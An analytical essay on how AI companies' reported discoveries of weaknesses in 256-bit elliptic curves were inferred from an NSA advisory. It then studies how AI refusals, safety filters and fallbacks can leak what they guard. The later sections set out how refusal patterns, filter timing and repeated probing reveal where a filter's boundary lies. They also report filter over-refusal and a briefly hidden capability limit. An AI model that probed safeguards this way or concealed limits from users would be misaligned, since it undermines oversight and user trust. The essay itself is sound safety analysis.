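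Designers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. P-256 is supposed to offer 128 bits, meaning the best attack should take about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack that takes noticeably fewer steps than the designers promised. An attack on P-256 that took 2^100 steps would count as a break because it would be about 270 million times faster than promised, but it would still need too much computation for anyone to carry out.

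### 30 November

Rumours that AI companies were holding back discoveries about encryption were already going round in November. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

On 30 November Anthropic published results on the mathematics of lattices. Outside cryptographers found the results interesting but not a threat to encryption in use. The same day *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to the timeline in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), he listed subjects including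 factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems.

Those are the problems behind RSA, elliptic curves and the main post-quantum standards respectively. Because Chen's order covered all three families, it gave no clue to which one might be weak. It was also only modest evidence that OpenAI had found anything, since a company whose models had simply become very good at mathematics might have given the same order as a precaution.

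### 2 December

Two days later, in a press release, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told the owners of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The reason it gave was that leading AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, but it named neither the companies nor the encryption systems. A joint statement by the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency added that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day.

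A separate, more detailed technical advisory instructed operators to list every algorithm they used and check particularly for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature scheme that uses Curve25519, and some older methods, among others. Operators who could not yet adopt post-quantum signatures could fall back on P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The NSA also tolerated 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment.

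Within hours, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, published his interpretation in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. He thought RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap and saw no new concern about the post-quantum standards. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the news had come from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum computers.

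### How much the list proves

The advisory flagged the 256-bit curves, which is the obvious evidence for this reading, but the agency might have flagged them anyway. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds*, the day it came out, that none of the flagged algorithms was approved for national security systems. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. The advisory's timing also has an ordinary explanation. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, and Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advisory came out 30 days before that deadline.

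The NSA's acceptance of RSA is better evidence, because an agency that knew of a serious weakness in RSA would be unlikely to offer it as the fallback. Similarly, in the first section's example of the eight explanations, an article that the censor let through was very probably wrong.

We can separate the two effects using invented numbers. Suppose an outsider who has read the press release thinks it equally likely that the discoveries concern 256-bit curves, RSA or something else. The outsider then reads an advisory in which the NSA flags the curves and accepts RSA, and estimates that the chance of the NSA writing such an advisory is 80% if the curves are weak, 5% if RSA is weak, and 40% if the weakness is elsewhere.

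| Where the weakness is | Before the advisory | Chance of such an advisory | After the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curves | 33% | 80% | 64% |
| RSA | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Something else | 33% | 40% | 32% |

The likelihood ratio between the curves and RSA is 16, which nearly eliminates RSA, but the ratio between the curves and "something else" is only 2. An outsider who thinks the NSA would have flagged the same old list 70% of the time, whatever the companies had found, would give the curves a probability of about 52%.

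The best of Valsorda's other clues were departures from the NSA's usual practice. The agency had long resisted hybrid schemes, which combine a post-quantum method with an elliptic curve, but in December it accepted one that uses Curve25519 and is already widely available. Valsorda took this as a sign of great haste. It reveals less about which algorithm is weak, because a hybrid stays secure if either part does. The NSA could therefore accept this one even if the curve were weak.

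### Rival readings

On 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote on X that the government had briefed his company and that the matter was serious. Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *Prince* that he had advised engineers to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. The security consultant Shostack (2026) wrote in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then softened this advice to "follow the NSA guidelines".

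Prince's first post may not be better evidence than Valsorda's deductions, even though Prince had attended a briefing. A cautious executive might tell engineers to distrust RSA simply because quantum computers threaten it, whatever the briefing covered. Prince's retreat is also ambiguous, because he may have overstated the danger or someone may have told him that he had said too much.

Others thought people were reading too much into the warning. In a post, Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called it a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. A former official would probably urge calm even if 256-bit curves were badly broken, so his post is weak evidence about the algorithms. Mark Dalton made a more specific argument on 2 December in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He observed that most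 of the NSA's steps take months or years, that some can't start until others are done, and that they are the same steps whatever the AI companies disclosed. He took "immediate" to mean that agencies should begin at once, and warned that trying to finish at once would cause outages.

On 3 December Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that he thought an AI system had found a method about good enough to threaten some elliptic curves. He took the acceptance of RSA to suggest that there had been no progress on factoring, though he also allowed an odder possibility, that an AI had proved factoring to be inherently hard. He stressed that the NSA has unusual worries because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later, and the agency has secrets to keep for 75 years. He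 is much less concerned about who might read his own Amazon purchases by then.

The warning at first puzzled the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who would have expected AI to do more damage to the post-quantum methods because they are newer and less studied. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) concluded on 3 December that the advisory's list implied a break in elliptic curves, though almost certainly not one that exposed working systems. He later added that "a reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense.

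Valsorda, Bellovin and Schneier were all reading the same sentence in the advisory, and Bellovin and Schneier both cited Valsorda, so they don't count as three independent witnesses. Their agreement shows that the inference seems reasonable to experts. Only Schneier's note, from a source he did not name, added new information.

### What NIST left out

NIST (2026) published a short statement late on 3 December saying that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and was still confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up their move to those standards and said that estimates of how long older encryption would stay adequate needed to be reviewed.

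In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian (2026) noted that the statement named no algorithm and referred only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, which include both RSA and elliptic curves. NIST's confidence also seemed to concern only the lattice results Anthropic had published on 30 November. If so, it was no evidence either way about the findings the companies had disclosed privately.

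Because its wording was so broad, NIST's statement was much less informative than the NSA's advisory, just as a uniform refusal is less informative than a selective one. This hurt people who wanted to know what to replace first. Soghoian thought it was bad that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful technical source while NIST, the civilian agency, said so little.

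### What the companies and the press added

On 3 December the *Financial Times* reported that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice results.

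The companies confirmed their part on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They had found the flaws separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name any algorithm that the flaws affected.

By excluding the post-quantum standards, the companies told defenders that it was safe to move to them. They also ruled out one of the three families that Chen's order had covered, which left RSA and elliptic curves as the obvious candidates. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026), the programmer Andy Wang cites the *Financial Times* report for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA, which would rule out RSA too.

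The reporting therefore supports one half of Valsorda's inference, that RSA is not the problem. The other half rests on Schneier's unnamed source and a process of elimination. Google's Chrome browser is also withdrawing support for website certificates that use P-256, perhaps because Google knows more than it has published, or perhaps only because it is following the advisory. As of 7 December no government agency or AI company had publicly said that 256-bit curves were weak. The inference is probably right, and the evidence for it is much better than on 2 December, but outsiders still do not know how much strength the curves have lost.

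The joint statement's disclosure that two laboratories had each found weaknesses with AI models may have helped attackers more than any hint about curves, because it showed everyone else with a strong model that the search could succeed. The companies withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They may have left out the dates partly because a rival could have used them to work out which generation of model was good enough.

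The warning also drew wider attention. Elliptic curves protect most cryptocurrency wallets, and by 3 December bitcoin had fallen to its lowest price in two years, although most of the people selling did not know what P-256 was.

### The 2015 precedent

Cryptographers had looked for hints in an NSA recommendation before. In 2005 the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised partners who had not yet moved to avoid spending money on the switch and wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. Its new list of approved algorithms kept P-384, left out P-256 and brought back RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

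This was strange because RSA at that size and P-256 are both supposed to provide 128 bits of security. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes evaluated several of the proposed theories and remarked that P-256 had "mysteriously vanished". The NSA said it restored RSA because old systems would last "much longer than we had planned". That is believable, but it doesn't explain why P-256 was missing.

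Suppose an outsider in 2015 thought there was a 5% chance that the NSA knew of a weakness in 256-bit curves. The outsider put the chance of the agency dropping P-256 at 80% if it knew of a weakness, and at 30%, for some bureaucratic reason, if it didn't. The NSA's decision to drop the curve would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raise the outsider's estimate to about 12%. That is enough for a careful engineer to prefer a larger curve, which has few drawbacks, but not enough to accuse the agency of hiding something.

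Wang now suspects that the NSA already knew of the weakness and that the AI companies rediscovered it. He argues that an agency surprised by a new attack could not be sure that the attack wouldn't extend to P-384, and he reports that Menezes has similar suspicions. The theory explains why the NSA was content to fall back on a list from 2015, but the agency may have had no better stopgap. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence against the theory. However, the British centre belongs to GCHQ, which long hid the fact that it had invented public-key cryptography first.

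Readers have interpreted the NSA's earlier opposition to hybrids in different ways. Some had suspected that the agency knew lattice methods were weak and did not want people to have a backup. Wang suggests that it knew curves were weak and saw no point in keeping them as a backup. Valsorda took the December policy change as support for the agency's own explanation, that it had wanted to keep things simple. Their interpretations differed mostly because of what they already believed about the agency.

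### Limits on the companies' research

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI-assisted work on breaking encryption. The story, which Geo News ran the next day as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described three proposals: security clearances for industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work, a "first look" for the NSA at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with AI in this field. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

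According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when".

If those dates are right, the pauses at Anthropic and Google began before the public warning. An outsider who noticed that the companies had stopped publishing could have drawn the same kind of conclusion that Georgy Flyorov drew from the missing fission papers. But a few weeks is little time to notice such a gap, and it was the leak about OpenAI that revealed the pauses.

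The proposals would extend control over ideas beyond nuclear physics. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. This resembles what happened to the Argonne physicists' letter in 1979, but a statute made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it was created. The government has no equivalent statute for mathematics. In the 1990s it tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

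The main objection is that secrecy leaves defenders uninformed while other people search for the same discoveries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", Soghoian told Reuters. One of the sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Schneier expected the pause to be useful for a few months, until openly available models caught up. Industry and independent experts argued more broadly to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that controls on research would damage national security.

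These critics are probably right that the pause cannot keep the weakness secret for long, but the NSA could reply that a few months matter while operators are replacing their systems. The value of the delay depends on how much faster defenders move during it than attackers do. The pause loses some of that value if it also stops American researchers from learning how bad the weakness is or whether it extends to larger curves.

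### Advice that informs both sides

A warning that identifies what to replace first helps defenders, but it also shows attackers where to look. Soghoian worries about the defenders who got neither a clear warning nor a reason to relax, and fears a hurried upgrade without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 computer fixes.

Whether a specific warning does more good than harm depends on whether defenders would act differently after hearing it. Suppose one of three encryption families is weak, and defenders can replace one family every six months while attackers can investigate one every four. If neither side knows which family is weak, attackers reach it after eight months on average and defenders after twelve, giving attackers a four-month lead. A public hint that identifies the weak family cuts these times to four and six months, reducing the lead to two months.

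If defenders have to replace everything in a single twelve-month project, the hint saves them no time. The attackers still finish in four months instead of eight, so their lead doubles from four months to eight.

Dalton's argument at the R Street Institute fits the second case, because moving to post-quantum encryption replaces RSA and elliptic curves together. Naming the weak family matters mainly because many organizations cannot make that move quickly. An operator with certificates on P-256 and no post-quantum replacement can move to RSA or P-384 in the meantime, but has a reason to only if it learns that P-256 is the problem. The hint in the advisory was the useful part for those operators. A vaguer document would have left some operators on the weak curve or led others to move to it from RSA.

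As a compromise, the NSA named the safe algorithms but described the danger only vaguely. Engineers who follow the list end up with safe algorithms without knowing why. This was reasonable, but it could not keep the secret from specialists, who could infer the unsafe algorithms from what the list left out. Those specialists would have included any attacker skilled enough to exploit the weakness.

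### Whether the NSA meant to be understood

The NSA almost certainly knew that people would read the advisory this way. Cryptographers had publicly scrutinized its 2015 list for years, and in December the companies were in "close consultation" with the government over what to disclose and when. Valsorda thought the message was "pretty clear reading between the lines" and that the calmer joint statement was meant for the general public. If he was right, the agency expected cryptographers, but not the general public, to see what the advisory implied.

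The evidence does not show whether the NSA wanted specialists to identify the curves or merely accepted that they would. The flagged algorithms came from existing rules, so the agency could warn people off them without saying anything new. An official who wanted to hint at the weakness would have written much the same sentence as one who only wanted to enforce the rules. Most likely, the NSA accepted that specialists would draw the inference because it could not otherwise give usable advice. This still counts as confirmation by suppression, because outsiders narrowed down the weakness from what officials would not name.

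A deliberate hint could also be a bluff. Some cryptographers suspect the NSA of promoting weak encryption in the past, and they might wonder whether the agency was steering people away from curves it cannot break. This is unlikely, because Anthropic and OpenAI have said that the flaws are real and have moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching sooner. They would have little reason to hurry if they had not seen the weaknesses themselves.

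## What the cases imply for AI systems that refuse hazardous requests

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. AI companies already have such safeguards for other dangerous subjects. They train models to refuse some requests, and they add safety filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those classified as hazardous. A user who gets help with one request but not with a similar one has seen information being suppressed, and might learn something from that.

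### The argument in four premises

Bostrom's 2011 catalogue of information hazards explains how concealment can reveal value, but it predates today's chatbots. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026 when it wrote, "Visible safeguards can be probed", in a statement reprinted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither compares an AI system's refusal with a classified document or a lawsuit, and neither has defended the argument below, which extends the historical cases to AI systems. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

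1. The AI system, or the people who built its filter, have information that the asker lacks.
2. Whether the system refuses depends on that information.
3. The asker can see what the system refused.
4. What the asker learns helps someone who is able to use it.

A refusal can cause some of the harm it was supposed to prevent only if all four conditions are true. Otherwise, it may still annoy people, but it reveals nothing. Each condition is true of some systems but not others.

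### What stands behind a refusal

The Energy Department's warning to *The Progressive* was informative because its officials knew how the real weapon worked. A language model learns mostly from text that anyone could read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. If a model like this declines to discuss a conjecture about a weapon, the user learns that the conjecture resembles things the developers taught it to refuse, which is very weak evidence about how the weapon works.

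However, an AI system may well have information that the asker lacks. A model has read far more than any person has, and could have combined public facts as Howard Morland did. Models can also now produce results that nobody has published, including the cryptographic weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

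A refusal can reveal whether an answer would have been right only if the system works out the answer before refusing, and often it does not. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, distinguishes blocks that come before the model has written anything from blocks that interrupt an answer. Only an interruption can depend on whether the answer would have been right, because the filter then has part of the answer to judge.

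A filter built on government guidance is different because cleared officials helped decide what it should catch. The best-documented example is a nuclear filter that Anthropic made with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Axios reported it on 21 August 2025 in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

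As Anthropic describes the work, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of risk indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

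The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not reveal secrets and Anthropic could not reveal its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

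The list of indicators probably resembles the Energy Department's public booklet of key words, which helps reviewers decide which files to send to an expert without revealing what is secret. Checking the labels was arguably more delicate, because whenever officials told Anthropic that a label was wrong, they were commenting on a particular piece of text, as the government's classification director did when he corrected the defence's guesses in 1979. The comments probably revealed little, because a test prompt only had to sound like a request for help with a weapon and did not have to contain correct physics.

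In the tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning, and only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

Real traffic contains a far smaller share of concerning conversations than the test did. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is concerning and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 9% of flagged conversations are concerning. After Anthropic deployed it, the filter flagged harmless conversations about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons, which staff cleared by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. So even with officials behind the filter, a flag is mainly evidence that a conversation is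 about nuclear weapons, which the user already knew.

### Refusing a subject and refusing only the right answer

An assistant that refuses any discussion of how a secret device works treats right and wrong guesses equally, so a user with eight possible explanations learns nothing about which is correct. If it instead discusses the wrong explanations and refuses only when the user reaches the right one, the refusal reveals the answer, as it did for the official who denied only the false rumours.

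Few developers would design the second system on purpose, but an assistant that tries to be helpful can drift towards it, because people expect an assistant to point out their mistakes. Suppose the user's eight explanations are equally likely. If the assistant says that one of them would not work, the probability of each of the other seven rises from 12.5% to about 14%. After it has rejected four, each of the remaining four has a 25% probability. If the assistant instead explains what the user should have said, the probability of the right explanation rises to 100% in one step, assuming the user trusts it.

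So a correction can reveal far more than a refusal, as the lawyers' brief did for Morland, and truthfully saying "that is wrong" reveals an amount somewhere between the two. At least one AI company, OpenAI, has a rule that covers part of the problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a policy based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and lists troubleshooting as one kind of help that can.

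Refusals have often depended more on a question's wording than on its content. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, two questions about igniting fireworks material. Both asked for the same technical figures, but one looked more plainly like a request for instructions. The model refused that one and answered the other in full. Refusing based on wording protects information poorly, but the user also learns nothing about the figures from the refusal.

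A critic could reply that a weapon recipe is dangerous only if it is correct, which is why officials' warnings in 1979 were informative. This is a good objection to filters that judge how much an answer would really help, because they have to take into account whether the answer is right. It is a weak objection to filters that check the subject, because they block a nonsensical weapon recipe as readily as a working one. Most of the filters that companies have described publicly are closer to the second type. But companies are working hard to make them more precise, and filters that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones would make refusals more revealing.

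### One encryption method blocked and another allowed

The promised cryptography safeguards are a case where all four premises could be true at once. Suppose two encryption methods, Alder and Birch, are widely used. Staff at an AI company know of an unpublished weakness in Alder, so they add a filter that blocks requests for help attacking it. They don't block such requests about Birch, because researchers who test encryption professionally need the help.

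A user notices that the assistant will look for flaws in Birch but not in Alder. Before noticing this, the user thought there was a 10% chance that the company knew of a weakness in Alder. The difference could have an ordinary explanation, such as Alder getting a filter first because it protects more bank accounts.

| What the user sees | Chance of seeing it if the company knows of a weakness in Alder | Chance if it does not | User's estimate afterwards |
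|---|---|---|---|
| Alder blocked, Birch allowed, for as long as anyone remembers | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Alder blocked since last week, Birch still allowed | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| Both blocked | 95% | 95% | 10% |

Much of what a refusal reveals comes from the date it began, as it did when fission papers disappeared from the journals. Even a model trained entirely on public text, with no information about the weakness, can give away a secret through its filter, because the filter reflects what the staff who designed it knew.

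Blocking both methods solves this problem but also blocks people who want to check Birch. Staff would also have to plan how to end the block. If they lifted it for Birch in the spring and for Alder a year later, users could draw the same conclusion from the gap.

The real companies' promise covers "widely used cryptography", and they named no method. If their filters are that broad, a specialist should learn nothing from refusals that the NSA's advisory had not already suggested. But a filter that treated 256-bit elliptic curves more strictly than RSA would support the inference that specialists drew from the advisory, and one that also distinguished between particular curves could reveal more than the advisory did. Allowing work on the post-quantum standards would reveal very little, since the companies have already said that the weaknesses do not affect those standards.

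### What the asker can see

As Anthropic described it in 2025, the nuclear classifier monitored a share of Claude's traffic to help the company find misuse. A user might never have learned that it had flagged their conversation, and so could have inferred nothing from the flag.

When one of Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology filters blocks a request, the system passes the request to a weaker model, notifies the user and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". The user knows that a filter blocked the request but not always why, because the filters also check files, search results and everything else the model reads. For example, a sentence in an attached document that the user has never read may trigger the block.

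For about a day in June 2026, Anthropic tried hiding one of its safeguards. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, the model still answered requests about building advanced AI systems, but Anthropic reduced its effectiveness on them without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The limit was a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because a passage in the 319-page system card disclosed that it existed, but users could not tell which of their answers it had affected.

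Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it won't. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had promised to make the limit visible, and a spokesperson had admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Developers who connect to the model directly would also get a reason for each refusal.

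According to the explanation that Zvi reprinted, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Censors face the same choice between precision and noise.

### Who could use what a refusal reveals

Most people could do nothing with what they learn from a refusal. A student who learns that an assistant won't discuss one step of a laboratory method still has no laboratory in which to use it. Refusals are more worrying when the people asking already have the equipment and a short list of ideas. Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

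A hint from a chatbot would be most useful to the kind of country that worried Bethe in 1979, whose scientists were nearly good enough to manage alone. Even so, a state programme may not need hints, because it employs experts and can run its own models. The hint would also have to be specific. Learning that virology is sensitive would not help a weapons programme, but learning that Alder is sensitive and Birch is not could save a well-equipped group of codebreakers months.

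All four premises therefore seem likely to hold only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a filter uses information that is not public, treats items within a subject differently, and reveals its decisions to someone who already has a list of candidates. Ordinary refusals of requests for bomb recipes or malware meet few of these conditions.

### How a refusal differs from an act of state

| | A government suppressing a text | An AI system refusing a request |
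|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Few, and each one takes officials' time | Millions, nearly all automatic |
| Asking again | Slow, expensive or impossible | Cheap |
| Who draws the line | Officials who know the secret | Company staff, sometimes with official advice |
| Who sees the decision | Sometimes the whole country | Usually one user |
| The rule | Often secret | Partly published, by subject |
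| Other sources | One government | Several companies with different policies |

Random variation in decisions protects a secret less when outsiders can see many of them. A foreign reader in 1950 could see only one objection to Bethe's article, and it might have been a whim, but a filter's random mistakes tend to average out over many requests. Companies can make repeated requests expensive. Anthropic charges customers for some refusals that come before any output, including in biology, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits the charge to the categories where its filters make the fewest mistakes, presumably to avoid billing many people for its own errors.

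But a patient user would recover only the position of the boundary, and companies publish much of that. Fable 5's help page lists offensive hacking techniques and a large fraction of dual-use biology, which is work that could serve good or harmful ends, such as virology, toxicology and drug design. This works like the Energy Department's refusal to comment on a whole subject. A user who asks about toxicology and gets a fallback learns only what was already on the page.

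Some published refusal rules make finer distinctions. Fable 5.1 will help find flaws in a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, but not in the compiled version that computers run. The system card explains that defenders usually have the source code, while searching a compiled program is more often an attacker's technique. The rule shows whom the company wants to help, and it isn't based on secret information.

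Models also differ in what they refuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology questions, because it is less capable than Fable 5 in biology. The later Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it has filters like Fable 5's. A user refused by one model may get an answer from another, or from a different company, so the refusal gives less protection. It is also weaker evidence of a secret, because companies' policies differ for many unrelated reasons.

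Government guidance could change that. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. If several companies adopted the same indicators, outsiders could learn less by comparing the companies. But if all the companies drew the line in the same place, it would look official, and people would give it more weight than any one company's policy.

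### Refusing widely

Refusing a whole subject reveals the least, and Anthropic came close to this when it released Fable 5. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could make the model available for other work while it improved the filter. The block affected a small part of all use but nearly everything within the restricted subjects. The Decoder reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose results appear in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions.

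Anthropic told developers in *Classifier Fallback & Billing* that it had tuned the checks for robustness first, so harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. In August 2026 the company retrained the biology filter after rewriting its "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and allow that serves much the same purpose as a classification guide. The change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

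Suppose the filter blocked 95% of both dual-use and harmless questions at launch, and the update cut the rate for harmless questions by 85%, to about 14%, without changing the rate for dual-use ones. Most harmless questions would then be answered, but a fallback would be much stronger evidence that a question was dual-use, because the likelihood ratio would have risen from 1 to nearly 7. That tradeoff looks worthwhile, since the dual-use subjects are on a public list.

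Most of this over-refusal comes from the filters, not the models. In June, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models themselves, and in its September card it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did worse on cybersecurity tests in the company's coding tool. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more harmless ones. The company deliberately kept a wider safety margin around cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, though Fable 5.1's filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

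The burden of refusals falls mainly on people with good reasons to ask. As of September 2026, the company advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. It gave captopril as an example of what such caution can lose. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

### Partial answers

Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative to refusing outright, which they call safe completion. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

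r = h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards saying as much as it safely can.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use questions and made safe answers more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it matched ordinary refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers in biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison isolates the effect of safe completion less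 well, because the two models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion models more helpful and at least as safe.

None of these tests measured what the omissions reveal. When asked about fireworks, GPT-5 said it would not give currents, battery types or wire lengths. This revealed nothing new, because the user had asked for exactly those figures. The risk is greater with a broad question. If an answer is precise about nine steps of a process and vague about the tenth, the vagueness suggests that the tenth step is sensitive, as a single cut in a long manual would. A model could avoid this by being equally general about every step, but its answer would be less helpful and would earn a lower score under the reward formula.

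Explaining a refusal raises the same difficulty. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models' answers, describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, and aims to add these without changing which requests a model refuses. Naming the subject ("this is virology") helps a harmless user and reveals almost nothing, but explaining why a particular step matters could reveal more than leaving the step out would.

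### Weaker models and vetted users

Passing a blocked request to a weaker model limits what the answer can contain. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. The filters were triggered throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company judged Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An answer from the older model cannot confirm something that only the newer one could have worked out. The label still shows the user that the question was flagged, but a user who gets help has less reason to wonder what is being withheld. However, the answer is poorer, which matters most to people doing the hardest legitimate work.

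Companies can also give some users looser safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, to individuals and organizations it has vetted. By September 2026 a programme for life scientists was running, and the company planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar one for cybersecurity. This vetting is a private version of the security clearance and has some of the same weaknesses. Someone with access to both models can see exactly what the public one withholds, and each additional person with access could leak what they learn. Applicants have to prove who they are and what they do, which will be hardest for students, amateurs and people at small institutions.

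### Leaving the material out of training

A model cannot confirm a fact it does not contain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep dangerous biology out of a model by removing it from the training text. The paper focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so developers cannot rely on filters or refusals.

Software first searched every document for words from a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the main training text. In one version, a second program then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The Energy Department's key-word booklet works in much the same way. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the filtered and unfiltered text.

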